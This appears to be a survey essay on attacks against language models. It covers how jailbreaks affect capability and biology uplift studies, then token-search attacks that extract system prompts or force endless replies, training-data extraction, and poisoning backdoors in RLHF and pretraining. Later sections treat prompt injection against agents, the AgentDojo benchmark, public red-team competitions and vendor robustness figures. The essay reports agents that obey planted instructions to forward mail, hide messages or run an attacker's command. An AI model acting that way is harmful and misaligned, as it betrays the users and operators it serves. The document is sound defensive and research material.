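The jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker using a strong model can therefore do better than an honest user of a weaker one, even when the jailbreak lowers the strong model's performance.

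The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different attacks. The attacks that reduced performance most in the 2025 study had a language model rewrite the request, and the 2026 study included none of that kind. Nineteen of its 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can answer, so a more capable model has an advantage. In a sample of transcripts, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Their results show that more capable models lose less performance under many realistic attacks, but not that they would answer correctly when the attack has garbled the question.

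Models lost more accuracy on questions that required more reasoning. On average, they lost 21.8% of their accuracy on difficult graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on a set that mainly tested recall. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from five sets of questions, all multiple-choice. A preliminary test on a longer task involving several actions showed a 40% loss even with Opus 4.6. Attackers who need a model to carry out a whole project may therefore still face a substantial loss in performance.

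Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, is the most worrying case. It searches for text that makes a guard classifier allow an exchange, while leaving the attacker's question unchanged. It got past Anthropic's guard classifiers in 92% to 100% of tests on 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on harmless questions by about 2%. Making the attack better at evading the guard did not make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to degrade a model when they argue that it is safe to release. They tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous ones, but their conclusion still holds because one attack that barely degrades the model is enough to disprove the assumption.

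### What the answer adds to a search engine

A correct answer is dangerous only if the attacker could not easily have found it elsewhere. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing. This shows that the refusals were weak, but not how much the information would have helped an attacker.

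Researchers measure this help, usually called uplift, by giving one group of people a language model and another group only the internet. Nearly all the public trials concern biology, and the early ones found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement that could have been chance. It also reports that an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. Later models helped more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025.

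Two larger studies from February 2026 seem to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had no model. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed.

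Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with or without language models. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring the help a successful jailbreaker would have received. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had the internet but no models.

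Those percentages represent four and five people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The group with models did get further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

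One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another reason. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work, so the trial's result is poor evidence about current models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

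Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models' help for experts matters more for the worst risks and will come first. Experts can check a model's advice and already have the practical skill, so the errors that held back the novices would hinder experts less.

This evidence supports a limited version of the claim that more capable models are more dangerous. More capable models give better answers to forbidden requests, and many jailbreaks degrade their answers less than those of weaker models. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how often safeguards fail and whether the attacker can act on the model's output. A more capable model with a strong guard classifier could be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and retrain.

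The standard of comparison is also changing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an already available model, instead of with a search engine. Ten novices used each model to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The Kimi K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. A developer can use such a comparison to judge whether releasing one more model would increase the risk. But if each developer compares its model only with the best one already available, every release can appear to add little risk while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

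## What else can an attacker make a language model do or reveal?

Jailbreaks get around limits on what a model may be used for, a goal NIST calls misuse enablement. Other attackers want to deceive the person using the model, read private data, or run up its owner's costs. These aims fall under the three older goals of integrity, privacy and availability, which Vassilev and colleagues restate for generative AI. An attack on integrity makes the system produce output that serves the attacker, often by exploiting people's trust in it. A privacy attack obtains restricted information, which now includes documents the model uses to answer. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely, consistent use of the system.

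The definition of integrity for language models is almost the same as for classifiers, except that "output" replaces "predictions". Output is a broader category, which can include a false summary, a link to a fake login page or a program with a security hole. The victim is often the user, who would be the attacker in a jailbreak.

### One search method, several goals

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (2024), Geiping, Stein and colleagues tested how many of these goals one method could achieve. They took the automated search that Zou and colleagues had built for jailbreaks and gave it different objectives. Their main target was Llama 2 7B chat, a small open model that Meta had trained extensively for safety. They also gave it Meta's standard safety prompt, which Meta later dropped because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

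Each search looks for attack tokens s that

minimise E[L(c₁ ⊕ s ⊕ c₂ ⊕ t)].

Here c₁ is the text before the attack, such as the system prompt, c₂ is the text after it, and t is the output the attacker wants. L is usually the negative log-probability of t, as in the exact-string objective. E averages over many contexts, so the search can find one attack that also works with system prompts that were not used in the search. For an attack on a single known conversation, c₁, c₂ and t stay fixed.

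To score an attack, Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies and measured how much of the target text each one contained. A score of 80% means the replies reproduced 80% of the target on average, not that 80% of attempts succeeded. As a first test, they asked the model to repeat a string of random digits. It refused, calling the digits "harmful and toxic". With 256 attack tokens, it printed the digits every time.

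| Goal | What the attack made Llama 2 7B chat do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | State that a television character is the US president | 83% of the target text |
| Integrity | Promise a refund that its instructions forbade | 100% of the target text |
| Privacy | Repeat a hidden system prompt | Up to 90% of the target text |
| Privacy | Email its system prompt to the attacker | 55% of the target text |
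| Availability | Keep writing | Average reply of 6,019 tokens instead of 128 |

The search needs the model's parameters, so it directly threatens only businesses that run open models. Zou and colleagues had found that such attacks sometimes also work on closed models, though Geiping and colleagues note that finding attacks that do takes much more computation.

### Misleading the user

In one of the attacks, a user who can't read Chinese asks a chatbot to translate a passage. The passage is gibberish that the search assembled from Chinese characters, and the model replies with a web link chosen by the attacker. The passage looks ordinary to this user, though anyone who reads Chinese would see that something was wrong. Geiping and colleagues leave open whether people would click on the link.

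In another attack, a car dealer's chatbot had instructions never to give refunds and a warning that its answers were legally binding. Given 64 attack tokens, it agreed every time to refund a $100,000 Honda Civic and asked for the customer's bank details. Similar attacks scored 41% on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 80% on InternLM-20B, another open model.

Misclassification reasonably describes the first attack, because a web link is the wrong translation of any passage. It describes the second attack less well. The promise of a refund is a fluent, relevant reply that would be correct at a dealer with a more generous policy, and it is wrong here only because it contradicts the operator's instructions.

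An outsider can also mislead users through indirect prompt injection, without getting them to paste anything. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which planted text made chatbots summarise a source incorrectly or hide certain sources from the user. An attacker could use the same technique to promote fraudulent products or send people to fake login pages. Many companies connect a model to a searchable collection of documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which adding a single malicious document to such a collection was enough to serve several different goals.

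Even people with relevant expertise may not notice such tampering. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied two attacks meant to get a programmer to accept code with a security hole. In one, the attacker logs in to the victim's ChatGPT account with a stolen password and adds a standing instruction, which ChatGPT then attaches to every prompt. In June 2025, ChatGPT sent no alert when this setting changed. The other attack uses a malicious browser extension. The participants had experience in programming and security, but seven of the eight who faced the first attack and ten of the 13 who faced the second missed the planted flaws.

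Those groups are small, and the attacker must first steal a password or get an extension installed. The study still shows how little an integrity attack may have in common with a jailbreak. Ryu and colleagues point out that getting vulnerable code from a model is much easier than getting malicious code. A teacher might ask for the same flawed program as an example, so a filter for harmful text has little to detect. The browser extension can also replace the model's good code with bad code before it reaches the victim.

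### Revealing system prompts and conversations

Perez and Ribeiro had already used handwritten requests to get GPT-3 to reveal system prompts. A competitor could use a leaked prompt to copy the product built on it. Geiping and colleagues searched for attacks that would make a model repeat whatever system prompt came before them, even one that ended with an order never to reveal it.

They ran the search on one set of system prompts and tested the results on others. One attack scored 90%, but results depended on which tokens the search could use. In a comparison of token sets, the score was 82% with tokens from outside the Latin alphabet, 73% with standard keyboard characters and 25% with English words alone. It was 80% with only punctuation and other symbols, whose purpose a human reader would not recognize.

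The target text in this attack differs for every system prompt, but a program can still check for success by comparing the output with the prompt. Operators know the prompt, so they can make the same comparison to block leaks. But a simple text match would miss a translated or encoded copy, and Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously proved that such defences work. Attackers may not need an automated search. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and test set.

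Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, consider a prompt leak fairly harmless if the prompt gives only general guidance on behaviour, but serious if it contains passwords or private data. They advise developers to assume that users can recover the prompt and to keep secrets out of it. Because a model can't leak a password it never received, this seems more dependable than training the model not to reveal secrets.

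Developers can't always follow this advice, because an assistant that answers questions about a customer's files has to read those files. Users can sometimes get whole database rows or pages of a document by asking for them, even when the operator meant the model to give only a summary. Outsiders can also get private data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which planted instructions made a chatbot coax users into giving their names and then send each name to the attacker as part of a web address.

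Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that each place where a system holds data needs its own protection. For example, rules on who may open which document don't protect a secret written into the system prompt, and measures to stop a model memorising its training data don't help if the search tool returns one customer's files to another.

### Recovering training data

A language model can also reveal text from its training. When a user types the opening words of a passage the model has memorised, it sometimes reproduces the rest. Classifiers don't produce text, so researchers have built tools that reconstruct training text from their outputs.

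Vassilev and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration. The researchers planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and measured how strongly the model remembered them. Their measure, exposure, uses the secret's rank when the model orders all possible secrets from most to least probable:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

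If the secret is a nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities. The exposure is about 30, the maximum, if the model ranks the planted number first, and about 1 if the model ranks it near the middle, as a model that has learned nothing about the number typically would.

Later researchers recovered real training text from GPT-2 by giving it many different openings and testing which continuations came from its training data. The risk is highest for passages that are rare or appear many times in the data, and larger models memorise more. Attackers who already know more about the data can also recover more of it. For example, researchers rebuilt parts of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and feeding each continuation back in to get the next. In another study, some models revealed email addresses more than 8% of the time, but they could attach an address to the wrong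 person.

Privacy attacks differ from most jailbreaks in that the output may be hard for the attacker to verify. An attacker can test whether a program runs, but may have no way to tell a memorised phone number from an invented one. A researcher with the training data can check it for an exact match.

Attackers have also stolen parts of language models. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier copied whole classifiers through paid services. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on commercial language models that recovered only one layer of the network and the width of its internal vectors. This information had been secret, but it is a very small part of a model with billions of parameters.

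### Replies that never end

A classifier does roughly the same amount of computation for every input of a given size. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so an attacker can make it do more computation by making its replies longer. Geiping and colleagues first considered suppressing the token that marks the end of a reply, but found a simpler objective more effective. They searched for 64 tokens that would make the model repeat a two-word greeting 24 times.

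Llama 2's replies normally averaged 128 tokens, and the longest in 50 trials was 178. The attack raised the average to 6,019. The model soon went from repeating the greeting to writing gibberish, but it kept going. A limit on reply length would have contained the attack, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge.

They also found 16 tokens that did the reverse, making the model end its reply immediately, whatever came before. These tokens could sabotage an assistant mid-task, or let someone shut down a system that was out of control. They tried but failed to make the network produce internal values too large for the computer's number format. That attack would have been more damaging, because services process many users' requests together and one such error could spoil them all.

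Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on availability that need only a planted sentence. The sentence may tell the model to carry out a slow task before answering, or tell it that it is not allowed to use its search tool. It may also tell the model to replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, so that a web address in the answer no longer works.

Length limits are a less convenient defence for reasoning models, which became common after Geiping and colleagues' study. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hard problems can need many steps, so a strict limit would cut off honest users as well as attackers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that even without an attack, reasoning models may produce long, repetitive reasoning for a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

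The survey describes several ways to make a model run longer, including triggers planted during training, text planted in pages that the model retrieves, and inputs that interfere with its normal stopping. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes attacks that insert an open-ended problem or a hard math problem into the prompt, so that the model works on that as well as the user's question. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes an attack that keeps a model in a nearly endless loop by repeatedly prompting it to reconsider. Such attacks are hard to notice because the user may still get a correct answer.

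Long replies can be expensive. According to *OverThink* (2025, since revised), GPT-3.5 cost $1.50 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 Pro costs $270. At those prices, a 6,019-token reply would cost about 0.9 cents on GPT-3.5 and $1.63 on GPT-5.5 Pro. Reasoning models can also use more than seven times as many tokens as other models for the same task. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list "denial-of-wallet" among the threats to availability, since a service's owner may run out of money while the service is still online.

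### What the attacks exploit

Geiping and colleagues found that many of the strings from their searches resembled programming commands. Llama 2 had learned to refuse certain requests in conversation, but it had also learned from computer code, where a program carries out its instructions. These strings appeared to make the model respond as if it were running code rather than holding a conversation. Other strings switched between languages, gave direct orders, or mentioned invented people as if they had authority.

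Some strings seemed to confuse the model about who was speaking. They imitated the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, or opened a bracket without closing it. The model would then close the bracket in its reply, as though completing the attacker's text. The strings the searches found also contained many "glitch tokens", fragments of web pages that have their own entries in the model's vocabulary but rarely appear in its training data.

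The evidence for these explanations comes mostly from reading the strings, but one experiment tests the role of code. When Geiping and colleagues removed brackets, full stops and programming keywords from the tokens the attack could use to steal system prompts, its score fell from 73% to 60%. Code helped, but the attack still worked fairly well without it. Geiping and colleagues say they have no evidence that any of these strategies is necessary.

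The search for an attack prompt could also fail if its objective was poorly chosen. In one test, researchers looked for a prompt that minimised the probability of Llama 2 giving any of a list of standard refusals. The model still refused, but in mock Shakespearean English, which the list didn't cover.

These success rates come from small open models released around 2023, so they are a poor guide to how often the same attacks would succeed against a leading model today. Some of the weaknesses were easy to fix. For example, developers can remove glitch tokens by checking the vocabulary before training. Vassilev and colleagues report that developers have since trained models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others and added detectors for planted instructions. They conclude that these defenses do not give full protection, and suggest designing products on the assumption that some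 injections will succeed. The overlap between code and conversation is harder to remove, because customers want models that can do both.

### A trigger for a whole kind of behaviour

All the attacks described so far work on a finished model. An attacker who can influence the training data can instead plant a backdoor to use later. In a classifier, a backdoor usually connects a trigger with a label. For example, the classifier might label any road sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. In a language model, the trigger can switch on a whole kind of behaviour.

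Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a secret word that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training. In this training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the less harmful one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly.

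The attacker is one of the people making the comparisons. They write harmful prompts that end with the secret word and mark the more harmful reply as the better one. They want the reward model to learn two opposite rules:

r(prompt, harmless reply) > r(prompt, harmful reply)

r(prompt + trigger, harmful reply) > r(prompt + trigger, harmless reply).

The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained without poisoned data, a seven-billion-parameter version scored the harmless reply higher than the harmful one on 73% of prompts with the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 examples, reduced that to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

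The language model was harder to corrupt. The finished Llama 2 models had the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100 examples, were poisoned. The backdoor then worked on subjects that were not in the poisoned data. A backdoor for a single subject, murder, needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed, in the attacker's favor, that nobody checks the comparisons and that both stages of training use the same prompts.

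The backdoor spread to new subjects under reinforcement learning, which developers also use to make good behaviour generalise, but not under ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned examples.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The first stage of training is more exposed, because developers collect much of the text from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even that share is an enormous amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer.

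Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a poisoning attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. In each document, the text turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase, to teach the models to produce gibberish when they saw that phrase.

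The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens)), summed over the n tokens of the text.

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

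Souly and colleagues planted a very narrow behaviour. Their model wrote gibberish after a rare phrase, which is a nuisance and counts as an attack on availability. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without any further training. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German. They planted compliance with harmful requests only during fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive safety training, but they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

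Rando and Tramèr had suggested the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. They based this on one comparison, in which training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%. The model saw more poisoned prompts in the first case, but many were repeats, and a model may learn less from repeats than from new examples. This is weak evidence against the much larger set of experiments by Souly and colleagues, although reinforcement learning may also behave differently from learning to predict text.

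Later work on fine-tuning mostly supports the idea that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number varies. In 161 training runs, *SilentCall* (2026) found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tried to make models answer someone called Michael in German. For one small model, 15,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced the behaviour 92% of the time in a single run.

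An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would require comments on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), which automated software could post.

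In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a backdoor survives later training and whether it can produce something worse than gibberish, two questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to four billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make a model run a command that downloads and starts a program of the attacker's choice.

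The backdoor survived, and the largest model issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, compared with 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. On a standard set of prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued it. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so 92.7% could correspond to a rate as low as about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for a system that receives the trigger many times a day.

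The poisoned documents that worked best stated the rule in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. Those that imitated a conversation in which the model obeyed the trigger had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they look like other pages about computers.

These results don't show that 250 documents are enough for a dangerous backdoor. In this experiment, a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The low document counts in Souly and colleagues' study may apply mainly to simple behaviours. But Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when the poisoned share was the same, and commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

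### Classifiers and language models compared

Attackers can use a backdoor for any of NIST's goals, so it has its own row in this table.

| Attacker's goal | Main victim | Against a classifier | Against a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: mislead | People who rely on the output | A wrong label, such as "legitimate" for spam | A false summary, a malicious link, insecure code or a forbidden promise |
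| Privacy: reveal | People whose data leaks, or the model's owner | Whether a record was in the training data, or a copy of the model | System prompts, private documents, memorised text or details of the model |
| Availability: disrupt | The operator and other users | Poisoning that ruins accuracy, or inputs that waste energy | Replies that never end or stop at once, or needless reasoning |
| Misuse enablement: get forbidden help | Usually people outside the conversation | Rare, as when reprogramming gives the classifier a new task | Instructions for fraud or a weapon |
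| Any of these, through a backdoor | Depends on the planted behaviour | A trigger that produces a chosen label | A trigger that produces gibberish, compliance with harmful requests or a command |

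## What changes when the model can take actions?

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service, to take actions over several steps. The model still only writes text. The developer describes the available tools in the prompt, and the model calls one by writing a short structured passage that names the tool and fills in details such as a recipient and a message. An ordinary program reads that passage, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer for the user.

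When a model can use tools, an attacker who can steer a few dozen tokens of its output may be able to send an email or move money. Tools also give the attacker more ways to reach the model, because web pages and messages written by strangers become part of its input.

### An assistant that answers email

Suppose a stranger sends a message that looks like a newsletter but also contains instructions for any AI model that reads it. A spam filter treats those instructions as more words to count. At most, the attacker can get the filter to label the message "legitimate" and put it in the inbox, and the attacker still has to fool the recipient.

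An assistant built on a language model may follow the instructions. What happens next depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

| What the assistant may do | What the hostile message can achieve |
|---|---|
| Summarise one message | A false summary, or a link to a fake login page |
| Read the whole mailbox | False or incomplete summaries of other people's messages |
| File, mark and delete messages | An important message that the user never sees |
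| Draft replies for approval | A false promise or private details in a draft, if the user doesn't notice |
| Send messages without approval | Private mail forwarded to the attacker, or fraud sent to colleagues from the user's own address |
| Use other accounts, such as a bank | Stolen money, or copied and deleted files |

Permissions are more dangerous in combination. If an assistant can both read and send email, an attacker can request a password reset for the user's account on some website and have the assistant forward the code. With only one of these permissions, the assistant either couldn't read the code or would have no direct way to send it.

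### Instructions and data in one stream

The assistant can treat the newsletter as a command because the newsletter reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the operator's rules and the user's request. SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, exploits a similar problem. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a developer builds each query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text and sending the text separately, so the database never interprets it as a command.

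In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests they can be fixed in similar ways. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. David C describes detecting injected instructions, labelling outside text and training models to favour some sources as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

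The comparison to SQL injection still holds for the cause, and the history of those attacks is a useful warning. They peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL, and safer defaults came only after a decade of leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

He suggests the confused deputy as a better comparison: a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, a shared compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A customer without that permission names the billing file as the place to save the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The usual fix is for the program to check what the person making the request is allowed to do.

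AI products can have ordinary confused deputies too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail. A developer can fix this by verifying clicks.

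The software around the model can track which tokens came from an email, but once the model has read them, its output doesn't reliably show whether they influenced it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks designers should assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow, and should not use a language model where that risk is unacceptable.

### Who authorised the action

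An action needs a different test from a classifier's label or a banned text. If a is an action and P is the set of people entitled to order it, an injection succeeds when

the agent performs a, and nobody in P has authorised a.

An assistant that forwards invoices can make the same tool call for a user or an attacker, so a judge who sees only the call can't tell who asked for it.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, traces every attack on agents' tools in the surveyed literature to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives outside material the trust it owes its principal, the person it acts for. The finding fits the email example well, but Chu classified all 116 papers alone, so the neat result may partly reflect one person's reading.

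An agent can't solve the problem by ignoring all instructions in outside material. A user may ask it to pay a bill stored in a file, or to do what a colleague requests in an email. To pay the bill, the agent has to take the amount and account number from the file, so a forged bill could misdirect the payment without containing anything that looks like a command. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer set of tests, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores them all will fail some legitimate tasks.

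The user's authority also has limits. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public attack competition, describes a shopping assistant that has been told its user is 14 years old. The attacker plays the user and tries to get the assistant to buy a gun. The order comes from the assistant's real user, but the operator's rules and the law forbid the purchase.

### AgentDojo

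*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether agents can do their work while under attack. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each simulation has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or the balance of an account, which the agent's tools can read and change.

The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every task with every goal in the same simulation:

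(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

Researchers put the hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in material the agent had to read for its task. A program then checked the simulation to see whether, for example, money had been transferred. They did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. All three are needed because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure but complete no tasks. The checks restore much of the simplicity of scoring a classifier, but someone has to write one for every goal, which is easy for a bank transfer and much harder for a slanted summary.

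In the original results, which are now out of date, the best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. A plain message that addressed GPT-4o and its user by name achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, but this fell to 23.2% when the message got the user's name wrong. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often accepted the attacker's task and then failed to carry it out. Jailbreaks also depend on the model being able to do what the attacker wants.

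AgentDojo has grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks and goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest against defended agents that used AgentDojo's tasks. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

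| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The last row is not evidence of a trend, because the rules differed. In the first competition, participants could attack directly, as the user, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in outside material. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. These rates are higher than those in the table because they are per session, and a session can contain several attempts. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones.

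The second competition allowed only indirect attacks and usually required the attacker to hide them. One scenario closely resembles the email assistant above. The user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the attacker controls part of a fake marketing email. To win, the attacker must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, without hinting to the user that anything is wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model evaluated the final reply.

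The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the secrecy rule, these figures understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini took it in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on the final reply.

In other ways, the competition made attacks easier. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger sending an email usually would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

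Real attackers can also try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Participants in the competition learned from each other's methods and their own failures, so their attempts were not independent. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

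Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the exchange as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who gets past the best-defended model may therefore need little extra work to get past the others.

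More capable agents were not reliably safer. Across models, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

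### Developers' own figures

Anthropic's newer models do far better in the company's tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, and Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, give these success rates for attackers:

| Setting | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, no extra safeguards | Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
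| Web browsing, with safeguards | Opus 4.6: 7.43% | Mythos Preview: 0% |
| Operating a computer, one attempt, extended thinking | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
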